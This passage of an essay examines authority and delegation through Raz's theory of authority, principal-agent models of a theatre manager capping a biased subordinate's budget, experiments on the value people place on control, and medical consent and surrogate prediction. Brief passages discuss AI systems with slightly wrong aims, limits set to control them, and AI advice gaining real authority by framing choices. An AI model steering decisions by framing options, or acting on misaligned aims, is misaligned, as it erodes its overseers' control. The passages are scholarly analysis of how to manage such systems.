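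The sailors are fools not to ask the navigator to steer. Socrates says that people who need help should go to the person who can give it, so a navigator should not have to beg sailors to let him command them, any more than a doctor should have to beg the sick to let him treat them. But even Socrates does not suggest here that the navigator should seize the helm. Like Ruth's pilot, the navigator knows only how to reach a destination, not which one to choose. Plato thought that philosophers could know what is good as well as how to bring it about, so his ideal ruler would choose the destination too. Someone who doubts that philosophers have this knowledge can agree that the sailors should defer to the navigator and still reject the philosopher-king.

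Himma tests Raz's theory on two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials always pass exactly the laws that right reason requires, but they regard the people as an inferior race and never listen to them. The people hate the officials and would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, officials judge no better than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them and are heard before important decisions. Coercians would do better to follow their officials than their own judgement. Himma therefore argues that if the normal justification thesis were sufficient for legitimacy, Coercia would be legitimate, but the thesis would not settle whether Consentia was.

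The officials' racism makes Coercia too easy to condemn. Coercia would be a better test if its officials were kind and popular but still never asked anyone's opinion. People would probably disagree more about that version. Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination, would object to it too, because its citizens would depend entirely on the officials' goodwill.

Raz can be partly defended against Himma. Raz never treated the normal justification thesis as sufficient by itself, and the independence condition would keep officials out of at least some private decisions. *The Limits of Razian Authority* similarly argues that he did limit what an authority may regulate, though reluctantly and not very clearly. But these limits do not restrict how officials may enforce their rules. Himma points out that a ruler with excellent judgement about where people should park could punish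 illegal parking with death and still pass Raz's test.

*The Limits of Razian Authority* finds Hershovitz's objection more powerful. Hershovitz argues that Raz's test ignores how rulers reach their decisions, so an expert dictator could pass it. He doesn't care whether his doctor reads the research herself or asks a colleague, as long as she gets the treatment right, but he does care whether a government decides behind closed doors, even when it decides well. People who have no say lose some control over their own lives, and the government fails to treat them as equals. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right", although he accepts that a fair procedure might produce results so bad that nobody should put up with it.

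Raz conceded that participation is valuable in itself and worth some loss in the quality of decisions, but he still held that a democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to make sound ones. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) replies that sound results cannot fully explain democratic authority. A defender of Raz might say that citizens have reason to respect fair procedures, and therefore conform better to reason by obeying democratic laws. Hershovitz thinks this defence would make Raz's thesis empty, because it could then accommodate any theory of legitimacy that turned out to be true.

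Investing Ruth's own savings is more like Hershovitz's visit to the doctor, but a workplace pension is somewhere in between. Suppose trustees invest the money of 4,000 members, who cannot easily move it elsewhere, and choose better than the members would by voting. Few members would want to vote on which government bonds to buy, but many might want a vote on whether to hold tobacco shares, even if the trustees had thought about it longer.

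### How a novice could tell

Plato's shipowner also cannot tell who the best navigator is, even if he wants that man at the helm. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), made being identifiable a condition of having authority at all. As Kirby quotes him, people can reliably follow an authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has it, so "to exist authorities must be knowable". It is enough that Ruth would learn that the adviser has authority from an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter, even if she has not yet made one.

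Kirby argues that this conflicts with Raz's view of government. Raz thought that a government with sound principles has authority even over Nazis and religious extremists, who might inquire for years without accepting that it knows best. He sometimes suggested that people of normal capacities could see this "in principle", but Kirby doubts that the phrase means anything useful. Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory was right, and his opponent John Rawls studied it carefully and remained unconvinced. Saying that Rawls could in principle have accepted it means only that he could have if he had held different beliefs. In that sense, even Kirby's dog could accept it if it were a libertarian philosopher. Kirby concludes that Raz must give up either the claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgement or the claim that a government may rule by true principles that some of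 them will never accept.

Ruth can leave that dispute to political philosophers, because nobody is going to force an adviser on her. But she does need to be able to recognise a good one. If she can't tell the best adviser in the country from the worst, the fact that he is better gives her no reason to choose him.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates doubts that someone who knows no medicine could tell a doctor from a quack. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), suggested several kinds of evidence that a novice could use to decide which expert to trust. She can watch rival experts argue. Ruth may not understand what two advisers say about bond yields, but she can notice that one answers objections while the other changes the subject, though a good salesman can also learn to answer objections. She can ask whether other experts agree, though their agreement is weak evidence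 if they all get their opinions from the same newsletter. She can also find out whether an adviser stands to gain from his advice.

Credentials help if the people who award them are competent, but Ruth has to take their competence on trust as well. Raz was not troubled by this reliance, since people depend on testimony for most of what they know. Such reliance works well in aviation partly because crashes are hard to hide and investigators publish the causes. A poor pension plan is much harder to notice, because it may simply pay out less than a better one would have.

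Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Similarly, Ruth can tell that a grandmaster plays chess better than she does because he beats her every time, even if she never understands his plans. So a novice can recognise a superior judge despite a wide gap in knowledge, as long as she can check the results.

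Investment results arrive slowly and depend heavily on luck. Among a thousand fund managers who each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years running by chance, and those are the ones Ruth is likely to see advertised. Even when she can check each choice, a short record may mislead her. If the choices are independent, an adviser who is right 85% of the time has an 82% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. One who is right only 40% of the time has about a 1% chance, so ten choices would expose most bad advisers. But an adviser who is right 60% of the time, no better than Ruth, still has a 17% chance.

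She could start by giving the adviser a tenth of the money and writing down what she would have chosen herself. That would work for choices whose results show up within a few years, but for a plan meant to pay out when she is 80, she would have to rely mainly on the other evidence.

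## The manager and the better-informed subordinate

Ruth's pension adviser wanted only what she wanted, but many people who know more than she does want something slightly different, even when they are honest. Suppose she manages a small theatre, and Omar, who runs its workshop, knows much better than she does what the set for each show ought to cost. He also likes bigger sets than she does. If she lets him decide, she benefits from his knowledge but spends more on sets than she would if she knew what he knows.

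In the 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström asked what range of choices a manager should leave to a better-informed subordinate when she can't use pay to align his aims with hers. A simple version of his model shows when she does better by handing over the decision.

### Asking, handing over and setting a cap

The right amount to spend on the next set is between nothing and £100,000, and as far as Ruth knows, every amount is equally likely. Omar knows the right amount but would like to spend £20,000 more. In units of £100,000, his bias, $b$, is 0.2. The loss from spending the wrong amount is the square of the error, so an error of £40,000 is four times as bad as one of £20,000.

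If Ruth decides without Omar, her best guess is £50,000, and her average loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

She could ask Omar what the set needs and then decide for herself. But if she takes his word for it, he will name a figure £20,000 too high, and if she routinely subtracts £20,000, he will add £40,000. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener in her position can believe only vague statements. With a bias of £20,000, the most Omar can credibly tell her is whether the set needs more or less than £10,000. She would spend £5,000 if he said "less" and £55,000 if he said "more". If the set needs exactly £10,000, Omar wants to spend £30,000, which is equally far from both. If it needs less he prefers £5,000, and if it needs more he prefers £55,000, so he has no reason to lie. His answer lowers her average loss only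 to 0.061. If Omar wanted £30,000 too much, he would sometimes have a reason to lie wherever the dividing line was set, and she would learn nothing by asking.

If she lets him decide, he overspends by $b$ every time and her loss is $b^2$. With a bias of 0.2, her loss is 0.040, less than half her loss from guessing. But with a bias of 0.3 it rises to 0.090, and she would do slightly better to guess. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289.

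She can also let him decide up to a limit. The best limit is $1 - b$, or £80,000 when his bias is £20,000. Omar then gets his way whenever the set needs less than £60,000, and otherwise he spends £80,000. When he hits the limit, all Ruth can infer is that the right amount is between £60,000 and £100,000. The middle of that range is £80,000, so she would have chosen the same amount herself. Her average loss is

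$$(1 - 2b)\,b^2 + \int_{-b}^{b} u^2\,du = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$$

where the first term covers the cases in which he overspends by $b$, and the second covers those in which he hits the limit.

| Average loss | Omar wants £20,000 too much | Omar wants £30,000 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth guesses | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ruth asks Omar, then decides | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Omar decides | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Omar decides, up to the best limit | 0.029 | 0.054 |

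If Omar's bias is £30,000, giving him a free hand is a mistake, but letting him choose any amount up to £70,000 is much better than guessing. A limit can therefore make delegation worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. This works until his bias reaches £50,000. At that point the best limit is also £50,000, and he always chooses the limit, so Ruth does no better than if she had decided alone.

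The limit will sometimes do harm, because Omar can spend only £80,000 even on a set that needs £95,000. Ruth would still be wrong to lift the limit whenever he pleaded for more, because he would plead just as hard for a set that needed £65,000.

### The cost of a veto

The pattern in the table is fairly general. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a manager does better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice and decide herself, as long as the conflict between her aims and her subordinate's is not too large compared with her uncertainty. She should therefore tolerate more bias in a subordinate when she knows less herself.

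Ruth lost out by overruling the pension adviser when he was right, but she can lose out by overruling Omar even when he is wrong. If he chooses to spend £50,000 on a set, she can work out that it needs only £30,000, and she will be right about this set if she cuts his budget to that. But once Omar expects cuts, he will ask for more, and she will no longer be able to work out from his requests what a set needs.

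Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the manager worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto has reason to propose what the manager will accept rather than what he would have chosen. But a veto over each set is different from the power to replace Omar at the end of the season, and nothing in the model is a reason for Ruth to give up that power. The finding therefore counts less than it seems to against the idea that delegation is safer when the delegator can take the decision back. The model also leaves out most of what makes revocability valuable, because in it Ruth knows Omar's bias exactly, the bias never changes, and the worst he can do is build a set that is too big.

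Dessein also considers handing the decision to an intermediary. Suppose Omar wants £30,000 too much and Ruth's deputy, who also likes big sets, wants £15,000 too much. Omar would tell Ruth nothing useful, but he can credibly tell the deputy whether a set needs more or less than £20,000, because his aims are closer to the deputy's. If the deputy decides, Ruth's average loss is 0.066, which is more than if she set Omar the best limit but less than if she guessed or let him decide without a limit.

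In practice Ruth would have to estimate Omar's bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) works out the best limit for an AI system whose bias the designer doesn't know exactly. The limit depends only on the variance of the bias plus the square of its average, so it should be tighter when the bias is larger on average or less predictable. In the theatre, someone who always wants £30,000 too much should have a limit of £70,000, and so should someone who wants £24,000 too much on average, with a standard deviation of £18,000. Reducing the average bias is worth more when the system is more predictable, and making the system more predictable is worth more when its average bias is smaller.

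A subordinate may also be able to do things the manager can't. Omar, for example, might be able to borrow a revolving stage from a friend at another theatre. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a capable AI system with slightly wrong aims can for this reason be a better delegate than one with the right aims and fewer options. Judging which is better requires knowing roughly how wrong the aims are, which is harder when nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions.

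### Formal and real authority

Even if Ruth decides to keep the decision about the set budget, Omar may still control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. On Germanwings flight 9525, the captain had formal authority, but the co-pilot had real authority because he had locked the captain out of the cockpit. Omar's real authority comes from knowing what timber costs. Ruth signs every budget, but if she has no time to study the drawings, she will sign whatever he puts in front of her.

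Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency, lenient rules, reputation and having several superiors among the things that affect how much real authority subordinates have. Some of these are signs that things are going well. If Omar's last ten sets were excellent, Ruth will probably look less closely at the eleventh, and he will gain power that nobody decided to give him.

This isn't always bad for her. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority encourages a subordinate to take initiative, though his superior loses some control. If Ruth studies the drawings herself and overrules Omar on four sets out of ten, his research into those four is wasted, so he has less reason to do any. If she gives him the formal right to decide, she can no longer overrule him, so he has more reason to find out what would work. A manager who is too busy to interfere may get better-researched proposals than one who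 checks everything, as long as the subordinate's aims are close enough to hers.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that use commercial AI systems to support decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority, even if managers still approve every decision. Omar could do the same by showing Ruth his favourite design alongside an ugly one and one that is far too expensive. But Ruth can talk to Omar about his taste or set him new rules. Park points out that a company can't do this with the values a vendor has trained into its model, so a manager may be free to reject the model's advice but unable to get different advice from it. When he compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when there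 was a legitimate reason to.

### Paying to stay in charge

In the model, Ruth cares only about the set. If she also enjoys deciding, she may keep decisions that she would do better to hand over. When the gain from a judge's choice, $g$, was compared with the final value of choosing for oneself, $f$, the size of $f$ was left to each person's sense of what mattered. Several experiments have tried to measure $f$.

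Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, recruited 108 people, most of them students at the University of Delaware. In the main version of the experiment, each participant looked at logic questions from her own quiz and a partner's for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. She then chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. While choosing, she could see her earlier estimates but not the questions.

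A computer picked the questions at random, so people who judged the chances accurately and wanted only the money would have bet on themselves half the time. By their own estimates of the chances, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.3% of choices to earn the most, but they did so in 59.9%. About two thirds of the excess over half was therefore overconfidence, and a third was a willingness to accept worse odds to rely on themselves. On average they gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice, or 8% to 15% of what they could expect to earn from it.

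People varied a good deal around the average. By the stricter of two counts, 18 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent paid to rely on themselves, six paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. Most of the costly choices were between bets with similar chances of winning. When the chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) reported a larger effect in the published version. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, though their beliefs justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. In the 2012 version, 64.9% was the rate among 22 people who looked at the questions and chose a bet without first estimating any chances. People may pay more for control when they haven't estimated the odds, though the difference between that group and the others could have been due to chance.

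*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) used a design closer to Ruth's situation. One player, the principal, started with the right to choose between two versions of a project and to decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. She could hand this right to an agent whose preferred version differed from hers. The experimenters asked her for the lowest level of effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. If he had privately chosen at least that much, he got the decision. Her answer showed the effort level at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over, regardless of how much effort she expected from him.

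At that point, each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later showed her the same lotteries without mentioning the agent or the project and asked what each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the money, she would have valued the two equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from handing over the decision 16.7% more than the one from keeping it. So if keeping the decision gave a typical principal a lottery worth £100, she would let the agent decide only if that gave her one worth at least about £117.

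Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide, in all ten versions of the game. The value also rose with the amount of money at stake. If that holds outside the laboratory, $f$ grows with the stakes, and even a large gain may not outweigh it. Bartling and colleagues cite two other experiments in which principals kept control even though the agent's interests were close or identical to theirs. They also cite evidence that entrepreneurs accept lower earnings to work for themselves, although some probably just overestimate how well their businesses will do.

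Other people are glad to be rid of decisions. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026) let about 800 online investors choose between lotteries for real money or leave the choice to a previous investor. A surprisingly large share delegated even trivially easy choices. The experimenters suspect that many wanted someone else to blame. In *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people gave up a choice more readily when they were less sure what they would choose, apparently because doing so spared them from deciding. For these people $f$ may be zero or negative, at least for some choices.

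### Does control have final value?

These results could mean that people value control for its own sake, but people might also pay for it because they overrate themselves or distrust whoever would decide instead.

Even in the quiz, overconfidence accounted for more of the excess than the desire for control did. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* similarly found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions, mainly because they overrated their own evidence rather than because they underrated the AI. But overconfidence can't explain the bets people made on themselves at odds they thought were worse.

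Distrust is harder to rule out. In the project game, a principal could set whatever level of effort would reassure her, and she valued deciding more when the agent's interests were closer to hers. If distrust had been her reason for keeping control, she should have valued it less in those cases. The evidence from the quiz is less clear. In one group, participants saw their partner's score on a practice quiz and how often earlier players had answered the question correctly. Across all the choices in that group, the effect of wanting control almost vanished. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few people who often bet against themselves, and the average premium per person did not fall. With 26 people in the group, the result could be due to those few people or to participants having less reason to distrust their partners.

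Experiments with AI delegates have the same difficulty. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had people choose separately whether to delegate decisions to an AI and to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. The experimenters conclude that the reluctance probably has more to do with autonomy than with distrust of AI. That is plausible, although participants may have doubted what they heard about the delegates' performance. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating in groups preferred an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, even though groups earned most when they could use an AI that negotiated for them. Some said they liked keeping full control, while others who turned down AI help said they didn't trust bots.

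Even if people are paying partly for control itself, it isn't clear what they value about it. In the project game, whoever decided also affected the other player's earnings, so some principals may have enjoyed having power over someone else. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who told his students in the 1760s that slave owners who governed themselves would never free their slaves, because of their "love of domination". If that is what people are paying for, it is a poor reason to let them keep control. The quiz avoids this problem because betting on oneself gave nobody power over the partner. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want the result to be partly their own work. It cites a study in which people rejected forecasting algorithms far better than themselves unless they could adjust the forecasts slightly. *What to Delegate, What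 to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI help with everyday tasks, likewise found that people value doing some activities themselves, whatever the result.

Habit is another possible explanation. Keeping decisions for oneself is usually sensible in ordinary life, because other people often have different aims and because, as Mill argued, judgement improves with use. Someone who has learned this may keep doing it in a laboratory experiment, even where it costs her money. She would then seem to value control for its own sake, even if she came to value it because it was useful.

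The experiments measure what people want, but control has final value only if it is good for people in itself. If what is good for Ruth is whatever she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, then her still wanting control after seeing the odds is good evidence that it is good for her. Some participants in the quiz still wanted control after seeing the odds, but more did not. If only Ruth's happiness matters, control is good for her only as far as it makes her happy, so its value is instrumental. Owens and colleagues make the more modest point that someone who loses money by misjudging the odds is clearly worse off, but someone who knowingly pays for control may not be.

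None of this helps Ruth much with the set budget, because the money is not hers. If she keeps the choice of a flat because she likes choosing, she is the one who lives with a worse flat, but if she keeps the set budget for the same reason, a worse decision mostly hurts the theatre and its audience. Bartling and colleagues mention the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which in 1998 abandoned what would have been the largest merger in history because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired.

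## The patient, the doctor and the stand-in

Patients bear the results of their treatment themselves, whereas the theatre pays if Ruth misjudges the budget for a set. Ruth's father, Martin, is 66 and has a small prostate cancer that his surgeon considers low-risk. The surgeon has treated hundreds of men like him, and Martin has no doubt that she wants him to do well. She still needs his consent to operate, and courts and ethicists have worked out in some detail what counts as consent.

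### What consent requires

Martin's consent is valid only if it meets four conditions: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity.

Disclosure means that the surgeon tells him what is wrong, what she proposes, what else he could do, including nothing for now, and how each option is likely to affect him. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a doctor must disclose. An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that women told about this risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, as well as any risk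 that they should realise this particular patient would think significant. Even if the obstetrician was right about caesareans in general, she had withheld the information her patient needed to disagree with her.

Understanding means Martin takes in the information, and the surgeon can check this by asking him to explain it back. Voluntariness means nobody forces or manipulates him. The surgeon may recommend an operation and Ruth may beg him to have it, but neither may exaggerate the danger to frighten him into it.

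Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Under English law, Martin has it if he can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice, even an unwise one. In 1993 an English court upheld a man's refusal to let doctors amputate his gangrenous leg. He had paranoid schizophrenia and falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine, but he understood that he might die without the operation.

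Ruth hardly needs such an explanation when she takes a plane to Lisbon, because everyone on board wants to land safely. Men with the same scan, however, may want very different things.

### What the surgeon's knowledge leaves open

The ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 British men with localised prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Donovan and colleagues (2016) reported the side effects after six years, and Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and cancer spread after a median of 15 years. Men in the monitoring group could have treatment later, and most eventually did.

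| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used incontinence pads at six years | 8% | 17% | 4% |
| Had erections firm enough for sex at six years | 30% | 17% | 27% |

Few men in any group died of the cancer. Compared with monitoring, surgery lowered the chance of spread by 4.7 percentage points, but it raised the chance of needing pads by 9 points and lowered the chance of having erections by 13. Let $s$, $l$ and $e$ be how bad Martin considers spread, leaking and losing his erections. If he cares only about these outcomes, surgery suits him better than monitoring when

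$$0.047s > 0.09l + 0.13e$$

If Martin thinks leaking and impotence are equally bad, he should choose surgery only if he thinks spread is more than about 4.7 times as bad as either. The surgeon can get the percentages from the trial, but she can get $s$, $l$ and $e$ only from Martin. If she privately thinks spread is ten times as bad, surgery will look like the obvious choice to her, and she may believe she is simply reporting the medical evidence.

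This division between facts and values isn't exact. If most of her patients minded the pads less than they had expected, Martin should hear about it, because it may change how much weight he gives to leaking. She may also predict better than he can how he will feel in a year. But he still has to decide how much that later contentment should count now, because follow-up studies can't determine that.

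In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (L.A. Times, 2026), two physicians describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure for a heart-rhythm problem. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was one correct treatment. But the teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and be well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring fitted that better. The physicians conclude that AI cannot know what matters to a patient. Their example supports a weaker claim, since the teacher could have told the symptom checker about the grandchildren, and a doctor who never asked would have made the same mistake.

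Telling a system one's priorities may not be enough, though. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, found that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond when patients state their own. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values of twelve leading models from their choices in 50 clinical cases. After a rerun with a newer model, it concluded that such a profile describes only one version of a model. A patient who consulted the same service twice could therefore get different advice because of a software update, even if neither the evidence nor his priorities had changed.

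### Asking the surgeon to decide

Suppose Martin listens to all this and says, "You choose." This can be an acceptable delegation, but only if he knows that the choice is his, that there are real alternatives and that he can change his mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. His answer would not count as delegation if he gave it because he thought the surgeon would decide anyway.

He can also give up information without giving up the decision. The court in *Montgomery* accepted that a patient may prefer not to hear about the risks. Martin could refuse to hear any percentages and still choose surgery himself, or study them all and leave the choice to the surgeon. He can't refuse to know that the treatment is an operation, because then he would not have agreed to one. To choose well for him, the surgeon still has to ask what he cares about, or she will fill in $s$, $l$ and $e$ with her own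 values.

Many patients want to hand over the final decision. Levinson and colleagues (2005) found that 96% of 2,765 American adults wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% wanted to leave the final decision to the doctor. People seem more likely to want this when they are ill. Degner and Sloan (1992) found that 64% of the Canadian public thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they got cancer, but 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted their doctors to choose.

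Attitudes have also changed over time. Chewning and colleagues (2012) reviewed 115 studies and found that a majority of patients wanted to share in decisions in 50% of the studies from before 2000 and 71% of the later ones. More than 90% of the patients interviewed in a recent Hong Kong study of conversations about future care wanted an active part in deciding, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Menos da metade dos médicos respeita os desejos dos pacientes*. These findings are compatible, because a patient can take an active part in a discussion and still want the doctor to make the final decision.

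Immanuel Kant would have been suspicious of Martin. In "What is Enlightenment?" (1784) he complained that it is comfortable to remain a child. Someone who can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for diet need make no effort, as long as he can pay. Kant blamed this dependence on laziness and cowardice, and on guardians who make people docile and then warn them that it is dangerous to walk alone. He thought people would learn to walk after a few falls.

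Kant complains that someone who always pays others to think will lose the ability to do it himself, which is close to Mill's argument that judgement develops through use. Kant does not suggest that the physician is wrong about the diet. Diet is a good example because people eat several times a day for decades and can find out for themselves what agrees with them.

Martin can reply that he will have his prostate removed once at most, so he can't learn from a few falls. He also did some thinking of his own when he listened to the options, judged the surgeon trustworthy and decided that he would rather not choose. This reply works for a single technical decision, but it would be much weaker if he had let doctors, advisers and Ruth settle everything since his retirement. A Kantian could point out that the cancer patients in the Canadian study may have handed over the choice because they were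 frightened. That possibility is a reason for the surgeon to ask Martin again a week later, though fear would not make handing over the choice unwise.

### When the patient cannot speak

Two years later Martin has a severe stroke and loses consciousness. He may soon need a ventilator, and his doctors ask Ruth whether he would want one. He can no longer delegate decisions, and he never chose Ruth to make this one.

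In many countries the law or professional guidance tells a stand-in, usually called a surrogate, to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the factual question of what Martin would decide if he were able to, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one he would make. Under the best-interests standard, Ruth should instead choose whatever would be best for his overall well-being. If Martin were a Jehovah's Witness who had always refused blood, substituted judgement would rule out a life-saving transfusion, while a narrow view of his best interests would require it.

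In practice the standards overlap. English law uses the best-interests standard, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Substituted judgement needs a fallback for patients whose wishes nobody knows, or who have never been able to form a view about treatment.

Disability law has moved further away from best interests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty said that states should replace substitute decision-making with support that helps people decide for themselves. It added that if nobody can establish what someone wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. Some governments, including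 Australia's and Canada's, read the treaty as still allowing substitute decisions in some cases.

The difference matters most for people who can still express something. Suppose Martin wakes up confused and keeps pulling at his feeding tube. Under substituted judgement, Ruth asks what the Martin of two years ago would have said. Under the convention, she has to start with the man in the bed. But his will and his preferences may conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler uses "will" for a person's settled commitments and "preference" for what he is inclined to do at the moment, and the treaty does not say which should win. (Whether Martin could have bound himself in advance against his own later refusal is a separate problem.)

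### How well relatives predict

All these standards, except a narrow version of best interests, require Ruth to know what Martin wants or would have wanted. Researchers test this by giving a patient and his relative the same hypothetical cases separately and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed his wishes with them.

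*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is wrong if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a surrogate can beat a coin toss without knowing anything about the patient. If 68% of patients want a certain treatment, someone who always guesses "yes" will be right 68% of the time. So Ruth's accuracy shows that she knows Martin only if it is higher than she could get by guessing what most people want.

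Surrogates may also rely on their own view of which lives are worth prolonging. In a survey reported in HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026), 5,965 people advised what a surrogate should choose for seriously ill older adults. They recommended life-sustaining treatment 66.3% of the time when a patient without dementia had requested it in an advance directive, but only 41.0% of the time when a patient with dementia had made the same request. Some may have thought that the patient had not imagined having dementia when he wrote the directive, but they still often set aside his explicit request.

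Ruth would probably suffer whatever she chose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients, and nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions, developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress.

### Predicting wishes from data

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, a computer might predict a patient's wishes better. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

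In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first working preference predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version of the model used only demographic data, another added the kind of information found in health records, and a third added details of the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. That is slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review, but the review covered different people and questions, so the comparison with the partners is stronger evidence.

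Critics of such predictors object that Martin deserves a decision based on his own values, even if a guess based on the preferences of retired men with his education would be right just as often. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to train a language model on material from the individual patient. For Martin, this might include his emails, his medical records and an interview recorded while he was well.

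The highest accuracy for a tool of this general kind comes from a very small study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an AI agent as their stand-in for decisions about resuscitation. Across five scenarios, the agent's decisions matched the participants' 86.7% of the time. But participants entered their preferences for each round shortly before the agent applied them, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent could work out Martin's wishes from old emails.

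Two other experiments used GPT-4 to predict a patient's treatment choices from their other choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues found that it was right about 70% of the time for cancer treatments after seeing 28 earlier answers. In another part of that study, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group reported 75.5% accuracy for choices between donor kidneys after one earlier choice, and 80.0% after five. In both experiments, the researchers generated synthetic patients from statistics about real patients' answers, so these patients were probably more orderly in their choices than Martin.

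### Digital twins

Language models that imitate particular people are often called digital twins. In the best-known study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite the model's accuracy of about 85% and suggest that an equally accurate medical version would be much better than most relatives at predicting what a patient would want.

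Comparing the twins' 85% with the relatives' 68% is misleading, because the 85% is relative to participants' own consistency. When participants answered the same questions two weeks apart, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The twins matched their answers about 69% of the time, which is 85% of 81%. Nobody has adjusted the relatives' 68% in this way. The twins' task was harder in one respect, since many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that Park's model was given the whole interview. A model trained on years of scattered messages would probably do worse.

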